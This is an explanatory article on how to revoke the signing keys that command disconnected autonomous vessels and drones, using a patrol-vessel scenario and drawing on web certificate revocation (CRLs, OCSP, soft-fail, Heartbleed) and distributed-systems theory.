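# Revoking credentials held by disconnected autonomous systems

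## Commanding keys and systems out of contact

An autonomous system is a vehicle, vessel or weapon that can carry out a task without a person steering it. Its owners want it to follow their orders and ignore everyone else's, so its builders can set it to act only on orders that carry a valid digital signature made with one particular secret key, called the commanding key. Anyone who can use this key can command the machine, whether or not they are authorized to.

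If a thief copies the key, or a government dismisses the officer who holds it, the legitimate command has to revoke the key (cancel it before it expires) and the machine has to stop obeying it. On a working network, one message can do this. A disconnected system cannot exchange messages with its legitimate command because of distance, a fault or jamming, so it keeps obeying the old key until something else stops it.

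Armed forces already use machines that work without a communications link. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza (2026), summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators think an operator chose the general target before launch and an onboard computer picked the exact one. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that another Russian drone, the V2U, likely works in a similar way, because intercepted examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them.

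### A patrol vessel

An uncrewed patrol vessel on a 30-day mission can illustrate the whole subject. The vessel contacts headquarters when it can, on average every 12 hours, or about 60 times in all. One officer holds its commanding key. During the mission the navy dismisses that officer, who has kept a copy of the key and has equipment that can jam the vessel's link to headquarters.

Thirty days is a realistic figure. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, described a 720-hour (30-day) engine test that allowed no one to touch the equipment, even for maintenance. Seapower's *Rolls-Royce Achieves U.S. Navy Certification for its mtu Engines* (2026) reports that a family of engines has since passed two such tests and won certification for autonomous naval vessels. The engine is only a small part of an autonomous ship, but the length of the test shows how long the navy expects these vessels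 to stay at sea unattended.

The scenario deliberately makes the officer a difficult opponent. The officer caused the loss of contact and, having lost the right to command, has every reason to prolong it. In other cases, a system could lose contact and its commander could lose authority for unrelated reasons.

### How the vessel checks an order

A digital signature scheme starts with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The officer keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. To sign an order, the officer's computer typically condenses the text into a short digest and combines the digest with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the order. The vessel computes the digest again from the text it received and tests it against the signature and the public key. With *sk* for the private key, *pk* for the public key and *m* for the order:

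signature = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

accept *m* only if Verify(*pk*, *m*, signature) = true

The test fails if anyone alters a single character of the order. If the algorithm is sound, nobody without *sk* can feasibly produce a signature that passes the test for a new order. The vessel can run the test without outside help, so signatures suit a machine at sea.

The vessel's calculation shows only that someone with access to *sk* signed these exact words. It cannot show whether that person was the officer, whether the officer still holds the post, or when the signing took place. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, lists attribution among the uses of certified keys, meaning that a reader can tell which individual signed a document. This is true only while that individual has the sole copy of the key.

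The builders could store the officer's public key permanently in the vessel, but then someone would have to visit the hardware every time the officer changed. Certificates avoid this. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder or carries a stated authority. The body that signs it is the issuer, called a certificate authority on the web. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) is the standard that defines the internet's certificates and revocation lists. Under it, a certificate contains a serial number, the names of the issuer and holder, the public key, a start date and an expiry date. The standard also provides a value meaning "never expires", which APNIC calls "incredibly foolhardy" to use.

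A certificate can be trusted only if the issuer's own key is trusted, and another issuer may have to certify that key. This chain of certificates ends at a root key, which the vessel trusts because somebody installed it before departure. No other key certifies the root key. Cooper and colleagues explain that chains exist because each user starts with only a limited number of assured keys.

For the patrol vessel, then, accepting an order comes down to five conditions:

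1. The signature on the order passes the test under the officer's public key.
2. A chain of certificates connects that public key to an installed root key.
3. The present date falls within the validity dates of every certificate in the chain.
4. The officer's certificate grants authority to command this vessel.
5. Nobody entitled to do so has revoked the officer's certificate.

The vessel can settle the first four from its own memory, the message and a reliable clock. The fifth depends on events elsewhere.

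Revocation does not alter the certificate itself, as APNIC points out. The issuer records it only by adding the certificate's serial number to a separate signed list. The copy in the vessel's memory is therefore unchanged and still passes the first four conditions. Cooper and colleagues expect the checking software to obtain a "suitably recent" list before relying on a certificate. Much ordinary software, however, accepts a certificate when it cannot get an answer about its status, a practice known as soft-fail.

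### Who has to do the refusing

The vessel probably also carries its own credential, which it uses to identify itself to the fleet's network or to a port. If an enemy seizes the vessel, headquarters revokes that credential and tells the port and the other ships, which then refuse to deal with the vessel. Headquarters can do this without notifying the vessel or needing its cooperation, even when the vessel is out of contact, because the parties that must refuse it are all still on the network.

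A commanding key reverses the roles, since the disconnected system must now reject the credential itself. Even if headquarters removes the officer's certificate from every directory and informs every other vessel in the fleet, the patrol vessel will still turn to port on the officer's order because it has not received the revocation.

The web's long experience with revocation is of limited use at sea, where the vessel checking a credential has no route to the issuer. A browser checking a website's certificate is online and normally has such a route, although it may skip the status check because the check is slow, or an attacker may block the query. Much of the web's machinery makes this check faster or more efficient, which does not help a vessel that cannot make the check at all.

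### New orders and standing orders

A disconnected vessel is cut off from its legitimate command, but it can still receive orders from others. The officer who jams the satellite link can bring a boat within short-range radio contact, or plug a cable into a maintenance port, and deliver freshly signed orders. These may be the only traffic the vessel receives in days, and they pass the signature check even though they come from the wrong person.

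A standing order, by contrast, is one the vessel accepted before losing contact and is still carrying out, such as the patrol itself. The basic scheme checks an order's signature only when the vessel accepts it, so revoking the key blocks new orders but leaves standing orders running unless the designers have provided otherwise. The Zaporizhzhia drones are the extreme case, because they could not receive an operator's commands and flew entirely on instructions loaded before launch. A thief who stole a key after launch could not have redirected them, and no commander could have recalled them.

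The vessel also cannot tell legitimate orders from illegitimate ones by their dates. A dismissed officer can backdate an order to before the dismissal, and the signature will still verify. The vessel's own log of when each order arrived is better evidence, provided the officer cannot tamper with it.

### Reasons to revoke

Theft is the most obvious reason to revoke a key. A private key is a number, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and the owner may not notice. Cooper and colleagues sensibly treat suspected as well as proven compromise as grounds for revocation.

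The risk from a capture depends on what the enemy captures. A vessel that only checks orders holds only the public key, which cannot sign new ones. A command post or portable control unit may hold the private key itself. A vessel also holds a key that can produce valid orders if its designers used one shared secret at both ends of the link, or if it passes signed orders of its own to smaller craft. Militaries do capture machines whose data they can read. According to Meduza, some of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and examine its code. They could also have read a signing key if it had been stored there unencrypted.

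When a key holder is dismissed, the key is still secret and the cryptography still sound, but the holder no longer has the right to use the key. Revoking credentials for this reason is routine on the web. Cooper and colleagues give an employee leaving an organisation as a standard example, and *CA/Revocation Reasons*, from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, includes changed affiliation and withdrawn privilege among its six permitted reason codes. It is less routine when the former employee can still use the key to steer a ship. People can also dispute whether a dismissal was legitimate, a question that does not arise with theft, since a small group seizing power could use the same procedure to dismiss loyal officers and revoke their keys.

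An attacker can also forge orders without stealing a key if the signature algorithm is broken, because the public key is enough to work from. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that researchers using one of the company's AI models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and that anyone can confirm it by watching the code recover keys and sign messages of their choosing. No production system was affected. In December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, in a joint statement with OpenAI. The statement did not name the algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell whether they include any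 signature scheme in use. Revocation is unusually hard when an algorithm is broken. Giving the officer a new key of the same type does not help, and the vessel can switch to another algorithm only if it already carries the software for it or can receive that software safely.

### From compromise to enforcement

After a key is compromised, four things must happen in order before the vessel stops accepting it: someone detects the compromise, someone with authority decides to revoke the key, the decision reaches the vessel, and the vessel acts on it. The exposure time starts at the decision, so it covers only delivery and enforcement. Detection and decision come before it and can take much longer.

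How long detection takes depends on the reason for revoking. A copied key may go unnoticed until the first false order. A weakness in an algorithm may go unnoticed for decades, and whoever finds it first may keep quiet. The December statement describes flaws that had "always existed". A dismissal needs no detection because the navy itself initiates it. The navy also controls the timing, so it could revoke the key during one of the vessel's regular contacts and tell the officer afterwards, which would almost eliminate the exposure. This fails if the dismissal is sudden, or if the officer expects it and starts jamming first.

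Revocations take time to reach users even on the open internet. Cooper and colleagues warn that reliable notice may take an hour, a day or a week, depending on how often the issuer publishes its revocation list. In APNIC's example, a list issued on 22 April 2026 was not due to be replaced until 1 May, so for nine days a user could hold a current list that omitted a new revocation.

For the patrol vessel the delay depends on the gaps between contacts, and an average of 12 hours is a less comforting figure than it looks. If *G* is the length of a gap, a revocation issued at a random moment waits on average

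E[*G*²] / (2 E[*G*])

until the next contact. With a contact exactly every 12 hours, that comes to 6 hours. If contacts arrive wholly at random, it is 12. Now suppose that nine gaps in ten last 4 hours and the tenth lasts 84. The average gap is still 12 hours, but the average wait is 30, because a random moment is far more likely to fall inside the long silence than in a short one.

Enforcement should then be quick, but the vessel must first verify that the revocation comes from someone entitled to send it. It must also keep a record of the revocation through a restart, or the vessel would accept the old key again.

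All of these figures assume that contact resumes on schedule, but the officer's jammer can prevent that. If the navy dismisses the officer on day 10, 20 days of the mission remain. If the jammer blocks contact for all 20 days, the wait grows from some hours to 480. During that time, the vessel accepts every order the officer signs unless the certificate expires first.

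## Why silence cannot tell a system whether its key is still good

Suppose the patrol vessel last had contact with headquarters at 06:00 on day 10. At 15:00 on day 11, a boat comes within radio range and transmits an order, signed with the officer's key, to move to a new position. Two different sequences of events could have led to this order.

In one case, the navy has not revoked any credentials. An enemy is jamming the satellite link, and the officer, who still holds the post, has sent the boat to get an order through. In the other case, the navy dismissed the officer at noon on day 10 and immediately transmitted a revocation. The officer's own jammer blocked it, and the officer then sent the boat.

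1. The vessel can act only on what it holds: its stored keys and certificates, its log, its clock and sensor readings, and the messages that have arrived.
2. The blocked revocation left no trace in any of these. The officer can send the same order in both histories, so the vessel's records can be identical.
3. Any rule for accepting orders works from those records. With identical records, it gives the same result.
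4. If the rule accepts the order, the vessel obeys a revoked key in the history with the dismissal. If the rule rejects it, the vessel refuses a valid key in the history without one.

Better software does not change this. A rule that accepts the order at random, with probability *p*, errs with probability *p* if the officer has been dismissed and 1 − *p* otherwise, so reducing one error rate raises the other by the same amount. A jamming detector would not help, because it would find jamming in both cases. Refusing suspicious orders is worthwhile, but a careful dismissed officer can start with orders that any commander might give. Acknowledgements let headquarters see that the vessel never confirmed the revocation, but they add nothing to the vessel's records.

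Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, attribute the problem to the fact that one signed message can prove a key is revoked, but proving that it is not revoked takes complete and current information about revocations. Nobody can deliver that information to every part of a distributed system.

### The CAP theorem

The CAP theorem in computer science has the same form. Eric Brewer proposed it, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it for a very simple service: a register, which stores one value that clients can read or overwrite. The initials stand for three properties, each with a narrower meaning than the everyday word.

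- **Consistency:** each read or write appears to happen at a single instant between the request and the response, as if one computer handled them all.
- **Availability:** every request eventually receives a response.
- **Partition tolerance:** the service keeps its guarantees even when the network delays messages or loses them for good, which can split the servers into groups that cannot communicate.

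Gilbert and Lynch proved that no register can guarantee both consistency and availability on a network that can lose messages. In their proof, one client writes a value on one side of a broken network, and another client asks for it on the other side. The server on the second side has the same information whichever value the first client wrote, so it must either risk a wrong answer or give none. For revocation, the register holds the key's status. Headquarters writes to it by revoking the key, and the vessel reads it when an order arrives.

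The theorem does not match this case exactly. It classes a refusal as a response, so a vessel that wrongly refuses a valid order has given an inconsistent answer rather than been unavailable, though the commander's order is not carried out either way. The theorem also requires stricter consistency than a navy may need, since a navy might accept an answer that was correct six hours ago. And unlike the theorem's register, which clients can change back and forth, a revoked key normally stays revoked.

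Hellerstein notes in *Complete CALM* (2026) that engineers apply CAP to distributed systems in general, although the original proof covered only registers. He proves a version that identifies exactly which specifications face the trade-off. Roughly, a service escapes it if new information can add to its earlier answers but never contradict them. His example is an election with three voters. With one ballot in for each candidate, an official can safely report that nobody has a majority yet, but cannot name a winner.

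By that test, the vessel can safely store "revoked", because no later message will overturn it. It can safely store "not revoked" only with a time attached. "Not revoked as of 06:00 on day 10" stays true even if the navy revokes the key at noon. Li and Feigenbaum recommend reading every certificate this way, as a record of what its issuer believed at a stated time. Later evidence then moves that time forward.

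### Freshness limits

The vessel therefore cannot establish whether the key is good now, but it can establish how old its latest evidence is. A freshness limit is the greatest age it will accept. Stubblebine (1995), in *Recent-secure authentication*, proposed this approach to revocation, and the claims of a later patent, *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*, state the test exactly:

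|*t*<sub>now</sub> − *t*<sub>stamp</sub>| ≤ *δ*

Here *t*<sub>now</sub> is the time of the check, *t*<sub>stamp</sub> is the time on the evidence and *δ* is the limit.

Stubblebine's companion patent, *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*, works through an example in which a signed statement can be used for only 20 minutes. At 09:30 an authority signs a statement that a user, John, is in good standing. At 10:00 it signs another saying that he is not. At 10:15 John asks a file server for access and presents the 09:30 statement. That statement is 45 minutes old, so the server rejects it, obtains the newer one and denies the request. Even an attacker who had blocked the 10:00 statement could not have used the old one after 09:50. Stubblebine contrasts this with schemes that only notify users of revocations, which fail if an adversary blocks the notice.

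With a 24-hour limit, the patrol vessel's evidence from 06:00 on day 10 expires at 06:00 on day 11. This cuts the time the dismissed officer can command the vessel from 480 hours to 18. The vessel correctly rejects the order from the boat at 15:00, but it would also reject that order if the officer were still in post, because a freshness limit does not distinguish the two cases either. The limit only sets in advance when the vessel's possible error changes from accepting a dismissed officer's orders to rejecting a serving officer's orders.

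How often the vessel refuses a valid key depends on the pattern of contact as well as the average time between contacts. The table shows the share of time the vessel would refuse valid new orders, assuming it gets new evidence at every contact. All three patterns average one contact every 12 hours.

| Freshness limit | Contact exactly every 12 hours | Contact at random times | Nine gaps of 4 hours, then one of 84 |
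|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0% | 37% | 60% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| 84 hours | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

The limit on how long a system trusts a key without contact is also the longest a revoked key can keep working, if the clocks are right. A navy whose vessels sometimes go 84 hours without contact must either let a dismissed officer's key work for up to three and a half days or have its vessels reject new orders for much of the mission, though they would still carry out their standing orders.

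Clocks are a weak point. If the vessel's clock runs an hour behind the issuer's, the exposure can last an hour longer, and an attacker who can keep turning the clock back can make old evidence look fresh indefinitely. Stubblebine warns that designers must scrutinise the assumption that clocks are synchronised.

One alternative is to limit how many times a credential can be used. Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008), in *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, suggest this for people reading protected documents offline, where a secure clock is often impractical. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) favours use limits for software agents because they act so quickly. An agent that performs 100 operations a second can carry out 6,000 improper operations in a one-minute window, but a limit of 50 stops it at 50 however fast it works. Use limits suit a ship less well.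 An officer who sends one order a day could make an allowance of 20 orders last from day 10 to the end of the mission, and might need only one order to do harm.

### Revocation as risk management

Li and Feigenbaum argue that revocation is a way to control risk, and that people are wrong to think of it as a way to provide security. Even delivering revocations to everyone instantly would leave some risk, because it would not speed up the detection of compromised keys. A tighter freshness limit reduces risk but requires more communication. The right balance differs from one use to another, so they want systems that let users set their own limits.

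A rough calculation shows how this would work at sea. Suppose that in one mission in 1,000 a dismissed officer jams the link, and that an ordinary mission has a 5% chance of an equally long silence. These figures are invented. Once the silence has occurred, the probability that the navy has revoked the key is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

Silence is therefore weak evidence of revocation. If the vessel refuses orders after every such silence, it will refuse a valid key about 98 times in 100. Refusing is still the better policy if obeying a revoked key does more than about 50 times the harm of refusing a valid one. An order to fire a weapon may well meet that condition, and an order to move ten miles east probably does not, so using one limit for both would be a poor design.

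Ronald Rivest argued in 1998 that whoever accepts the certificate should choose the limit, since that party suffers if the decision is wrong. Others favored the merchant or the issuer, whose reputations are at stake. Li and Feigenbaum mostly side with Rivest, but add that an insurer who takes over the loss has good reason to set the limit, even though only the acceptor can enforce it when deciding whether to accept the certificate.

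With an uncrewed vessel, these roles are completely separate. The vessel accepts the order, but the navy and anyone in the vessel's path bear the loss. The navy can set the limit before departure and have the vessel enforce it, but the people in the vessel's path have no say in what that limit is.

### Weak and strong stale-safety

The evidence must be recent and must also cover the particular act. Krishnan and colleagues define this requirement precisely through two properties. Under weak stale-safety, a system may act only if its latest refresh of the user's credentials showed that the act was authorised when the refresh took place. That refresh may come before or after the request. Strong stale-safety requires a refresh after the request and before the act.

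Their main example is a group that shares encrypted documents. With times added for illustration, a member's computer refreshes her credentials at 12:00, and the administrator removes her from the group at 12:05. At 13:00 someone adds a new document. At 14:00 she asks her computer, which hasn't refreshed her credentials since 12:00, to open both the new document and an old one.

Under a naive rule, the computer opens both documents because it still lists her as a member. The weak property permits only the old document, which she was entitled to read at 12:00, so she learns nothing new. Under the strong property, the computer must contact the server before opening either document, so it detects her removal and opens neither. Krishnan and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches every possible state of a design, to verify the weak property for the component that enforces access.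 They also specified a natural-looking design that violates the weak property.

On the patrol vessel, the weak property would stop the officer from using any power supposedly granted after 06:00 on day 10. The officer could still use the old powers until day 30, because the property does not limit the age of the refresh. Krishnan and colleagues define "timely" versions of both properties that add such a limit. A disconnected system needs the timely version for weak stale-safety to restrain a dismissed commander at all.

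They consider the weak property acceptable for reading but risky for making changes, since others may rely on a wrongful change before anyone can undo it. Moving a ship or firing a weapon is clearly a risky change. Their advice therefore implies that the vessel needs the strong property, which it cannot satisfy through a jammed link.

### Refreshing a credential or checking for revocation

A refresh can replace a credential, while a plain revocation check shows only whether the old one is still good. Suppose the navy enlarges the officer's patrol area, revoking certificate 41 and issuing certificate 57, which still grants command of the vessel. At the next contact, a vessel that only checks certificate 41 finds it revoked and rejects the officer's orders, while one that refreshes replaces 41 with 57 and accepts them. Ravi Sandhu, one of Krishnan's co-authors, later proved with Mehrnoosh Shakarami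 that refreshing credentials permits some legitimate access that a plain revocation check denies.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) contains a related proof that a software task already under way can continue after one of the grants behind it is revoked, as long as the system repeats the authorisation using other current grants that suffice without the revoked one. This lets a navy that changes officers often avoid stopping a vessel for a clerical reason. But repeating the authorisation requires contact, just as a revocation check does, so a vessel cannot do it during the silence.

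### Acts that overlap with a revocation

Collaborative software has the same problem when people edit shared documents offline. Each device keeps its own copy and exchanges changes with the others when it can, so someone may make an edit before news of a revocation reaches their device. Researchers call two events concurrent when neither appears in the recorded history of the other.

*GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) proves how one such system behaves even when some devices cheat. In its example, Alice shares a travel plan with Bob, who lets Eve, an engineer at a customer's plant, edit one entry. Someone steals Eve's tablet, and Alice revokes its access. By then Alice has received one edit from the tablet but not a second. Once the revocation has spread, every honest device keeps the first edit and drops the second, even if Eve made it before the theft.

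*Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein, 2026) concludes that a revocation must cancel concurrent acts as well as later ones. This can destroy honest work, but letting concurrent acts stand is worse. Each edit lists the earlier events that its author had received, and a revoked user can leave the revocation off the list to make a new edit look older. The paper calls its requirement "revocation safety", meaning that an act that is unauthorised now must not become authorised by being backdated. Its machine-checked proofs cover only simplified algorithms. The one that allows revocation fixes everybody's permissions when the group is created and lets only the creator revoke them.

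For reading, Kuessner and colleagues let a revoked user keep access to data written concurrently with the revocation, because another device may already have sent the user that data and nobody can take it back. When nothing is concurrent with a revocation, their system gives the same results as a central authority would.

Their guarantees depend on honest devices eventually being able to communicate. Until then, a device applies edits that look valid and reverses them if a revocation arrives. An autonomous vessel can likewise delete an order from its log, but it cannot reverse a collision or a missile launch. Carrying out most orders that matter is like disclosing data, because a later revocation can only prevent the next one.

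Reconnecting does not always reveal whether a revocation was legitimate, either. Dougal (2026), in *ERA*, considers two group administrators who revoke each other. They may have acted independently during a network delay, or one may have seen the other's revocation and backdated a reply in revenge. The shared records can be identical in both cases, so no device can tell which occurred, and Dougal concludes that the group needs outside information. He proposes an arbiter, trusted by both administrators, that periodically announces which events it has received. Any event it has not yet received counts as later than those it has announced, whatever date the sender gives. On the patrol vessel, a tamper-proof log of arrival times could serve a similar purpose.

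### Choosing what silence means

No rule can be right in both of the vessel's histories, but the designer can still choose which error the vessel makes, when, and for which orders. For example, the vessel could accept every properly signed order for 24 hours after its last contact, and then only orders to hold fire or return to port. A lease, a grant of authority that ends unless someone renews it, builds a similar choice into the credential.

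The designer can also change what counts as a complete order. The vessel's records were identical only because the officer could send the same message in both histories. Suppose the vessel also requires a statement from headquarters, signed within the past 24 hours, that the officer's key is still good. An officer in post who can reach headquarters can get one and send it with the boat. The dismissed officer cannot get one after noon on day 10, and any statement saved earlier is too old by noon on day 11. Jamming the vessel's satellite link no longer hides the difference between the two officers, because the evidence has to arrive with the order.

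## Revocation lists and online status checks

Web issuers supply signed, dated evidence about certificates in two forms. A revocation list covers every unexpired certificate that an issuer has cancelled, and an online status check returns the status of one certificate on request. The designers of both assumed that the checking computer could reach a server. Much of the debate since then has been about what the computer should do when it cannot, and the patrol vessel faces the same problem.

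### Revocation lists

An issuer periodically republishes its certificate revocation list (CRL). Each entry gives the serial number of a revoked certificate and the time of revocation, sometimes with a reason. The list also has an issue date and a next-update date, by which the issuer expects to replace it. APNIC's example is a nine-day list from Let's Encrypt, the web's largest issuer, with 1,562 entries.

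A program that checks a certificate against a list does the following:

1. It reads the list's web address from the certificate.
2. It downloads the list, unless it already has a current copy.
3. It verifies the issuer's signature on the list, through a chain to a root key.
4. It confirms that the next-update date has not passed.
5. It searches the list for the certificate's serial number.

If the number is absent, the issuer had not revoked the certificate when it compiled the list. The program can reuse the list until the next-update date, which the issuer chooses. Where more caution is needed, the program can require a newer list.

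A stored list works offline as long as it is current. If the navy loads one just before departure, the vessel will reject any key already revoked, such as one a thief copied during an earlier mission. The list has no entry for an officer whom the navy dismisses on day 10, and the officer's jammer blocks any newer list.

On the web, the main complaint about lists was their size. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) covered 2,800 lists and found that an entry took up 38 bytes on average. Half the lists were under 900 bytes, but the big issuers had long ones, so the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kB. The largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB, and a browser would have to download all of it to check one certificate before opening a page. Size would hardly matter to a navy, because 1,000 revoked commanding certificates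 at 38 bytes each would fit in 38 kB.

### Online status checks

The Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP, avoids the long download. The program sends the issuer's server the certificate's serial number and codes that identify the issuer, and the server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A "good" answer means only that the issuer has not revoked a certificate with that number. APNIC notes that it does not prove the issuer ever created one.

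Like a revocation list, the answer to an online check has an issue time and a next-update time, and the program can store it until the next update. One of APNIC's examples lasted seven days. According to Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, the rules for web issuers allowed up to ten. Issuers generally take the answers from their current revocation list, so an online check is often no more recent than the list.

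A program can request a fresh reply by putting a random number in its query, and the server copies that number into the signed reply. A recorded reply would contain the wrong number. However, the protocol also lets issuers sign replies in advance, and these cannot contain the number because the program chooses it later.

Suppose the vessel fetched a status response valid for seven days at its last contact, at 06:00 on day 10, and the navy dismissed the officer and revoked the officer's certificate at noon that day. The stored response would remain valid until 06:00 on day 17, so the vessel would accept the officer's commands for 162 hours after the dismissal. It would then have to request a new response over a jammed link.

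### Why browsers chose soft-fail

A browser that gets no answer can soft-fail, accepting the certificate anyway, or hard-fail, refusing it. The certificate standard calls the status "undetermined" in this case but, as Liu and colleagues point out, does not specify what should happen next. Nearly all browser makers chose soft-fail.

Adam Langley of Google explained why on his blog, ImperialViolet, first in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) and more fully in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Checks often fail for innocent reasons. A hotel's wireless network may require guests to log in on an encrypted page while blocking all other sites, including the server that could confirm the page's certificate. Under hard-fail, the guest could never log in. Hard-fail would also let anyone who knocked out an issuer's status server take down many of the websites that used that issuer.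 Attackers would start to target those servers, and Langley doubted that issuers could afford the defences.

He then argued that soft-fail checks were useless. To impersonate a website with a stolen key, an attacker must first intercept traffic between the victim and the site. An attacker who does this with a fake wireless access point nearby can also drop the status query, because all the victim's traffic passes through that access point. A government that controls a country's cables can do the same.

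Other attackers can intercept a site's traffic but not the revocation query, for instance by hijacking the site's domain name. They can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate, a practice called stapling that browsers accept from honest servers. The saved answer usually stays valid until after the hijacking ends. While they control the site, the attackers can also obtain new certificates from one issuer after another, and the owner has to find and revoke each one.

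He allowed one exception, for a criminal who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key, because the criminal usually has no control over the recipient's network and a status check may well get through. Mutton adds cases that involve no interception, such as a certificate for a deceptive name like paypol.com.

The argument relies on the fact that, on the web, an attacker who can exploit a revoked certificate can usually block the check too. At sea, an attacker may be able to do only the first. Anyone with the officer's key and a suitable radio can send the vessel an order, but cutting its satellite link also takes a jammer. A thief without a jammer is in the same position as the criminal with the email, and even a soft-fail check would usually catch the thief whenever the link was working. Langley is right about the dismissed officer, who does have a jammer. The officer can block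 the check, and a vessel that soft-fails then obeys the order.

### The case for hard-fail

Liu and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that if an attacker can switch off checking by blocking a query, the secure response is to refuse the certificate (hard-fail). Hard-fail would alert users to the risk, and customers would put pressure on issuers whose servers kept failing. To counter attacks on those servers, content delivery networks (companies that keep copies of files on many servers) could distribute the lists and status answers, since these are files that change only occasionally.

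That last reply has proved only partly right. Issuers did turn to delivery networks, but *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that one of them, Akamai, served 62% of all revocation responses, so the single point of failure had moved from the issuer to its supplier. Errors also still happen. GlobalSign's *OCSP Request Errors* (2026) records a fault involving the issuer's delivery networks. GlobalSign restored full service on 8 April and monitored it for five more days before closing the incident. Under universal hard-fail, a browser that hit such an error with no stored answer would have refused to open the page.

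Hard-fail is more practical for an organisation that runs its own issuer and computers. Microsoft's Edge browser has a setting for this, described in text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge*. The setting rejects any certificate whose status the browser cannot obtain, but it applies only to certificates that lead back to a private root key, such as a company's own. A navy is in a similar position because it controls the root key, the status server and the vessel.

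But it does not control the radio spectrum. If the vessel hard-fails on every order, an enemy without a key can stop all new orders by jamming one link. Langley's worry about status servers applies almost unchanged, because a hard-fail rule gives the enemy a stronger reason to jam.

### Heartbleed and the 2015 measurements

The web's largest test of revocation came in April 2014 with Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption software used by many web servers. It let attackers steal private keys remotely, and Mutton notes that most servers' logs were unlikely to show whether anyone had. Owners therefore had to treat every exposed key as suspect, and they revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week.

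*Let's Revoke* (Smith, Dickinson and Seamons) reports that the revoked share of active certificates rose from about 1% to nearly 11%. Revocation lists grew accordingly, and Cloudflare estimated that one issuer's bandwidth bill went up by $400,000 a month (cited in Schanck 2025, *Clubcards for the WebPKI*). Even so, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that after a month only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so. The speed of delivery made no difference for the other 87%, because nobody had yet decided to revoke those certificates.

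Revoking a certificate did not always help, either. The consulting firm Accenture replaced its exposed certificate and had the old one revoked, but the revocation appeared only on a revocation list, and Firefox had stopped reading these lists. Mutton pointed out that anyone who had stolen the key could still deceive Firefox users until the certificate expired that November. Chrome users were safe because Google had added the certificate to its own list.

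Liu and colleagues measured how common such gaps were. They extracted about 5 million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the whole IPv4 internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015. Every day for six months, they downloaded the revocation lists that these certificates pointed to. By the end, more than 8% of unexpired certificates were revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed. The issuers of 4,384 certificates had no ordinary way to tell anyone of a revocation, because those certificates gave no address for either a list or a status server.

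To test browsers, the team installed its own root certificate in each one and built 244 configurations, each with its own web server. The team varied the length of the certificate chain, which certificate was revoked, and whether the revocation information came from a list or from OCSP. Some configurations used "extended validation" certificates, for which the issuer checks the owner's identity more thoroughly. In others, the status server was missing, did not respond or returned an error. A script then tried to fetch a file from every server, and a successful fetch meant the browser had accepted the certificate.

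The team tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. With default settings, no desktop browser both checked every certificate in the chain and refused those it could not check. Internet Explorer did best, and version 11 rejected a website's certificate when its status was unavailable. Chrome made full checks only for extended validation certificates, and Firefox ignored revocation lists.

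None of the mobile browsers the team tested checked whether certificates had been revoked. The Android browsers asked servers to attach a status answer, but accepted the certificate even when the answer was "revoked". Most of these tests ran on simulators, and the team could not test Firefox for Android. The findings describe 2015 software, and desktop Firefox in particular has changed a great deal since. The team believed mobile developers had deliberately left out the checks to save bandwidth. Designers of a vessel with a slow satellite link would be tempted to do the same.

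### Lists pushed by browser makers

Langley's 2012 post announced that Chrome would replace online checks with a list called a CRLSet. Google would compile it from the important revocations in issuers' own lists and send it to every copy of the browser through Chrome's update system. Mozilla later built a similar list for Firefox, OneCRL, which covers only intermediate certificates, the ones that issuers use to sign other certificates. Keys at that level have been cracked. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered several from one issuer, including one that was the number 4.

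A pushed list is harder to block than an online check. An attacker needs to block an online check only during the attack, but must block every update to a pushed list from the moment of revocation. Langley conceded that someone who controlled all of a user's traffic for a long time could block the updates, and called this "a pretty fundamental limit".

The same is true at sea. If the vessel relied only on online checks and stored no answers, the officer would need to jam the link only for the few minutes it takes to deliver an order. With pushed revocations, the officer has to start jamming before the revocation arrives. Suppose contacts come at random, 12 hours apart on average, and the officer starts jamming six hours after the navy sends the revocation. The chance that the vessel already has it is 1 − e<sup>−6/12</sup>, or about 39%. If the officer takes a day to react, the chance rises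 to 86%. But an officer who is already jamming before the dismissal can keep the revocation from arriving by continuing for the rest of the mission.

According to text/plain, Edge on a computer with no internet connection gets a new CRLSet, the browser's pushed revocation list, only when someone installs a new version of the browser. Under the same arrangement, the vessel would have to wait until it returned to port for a new list.

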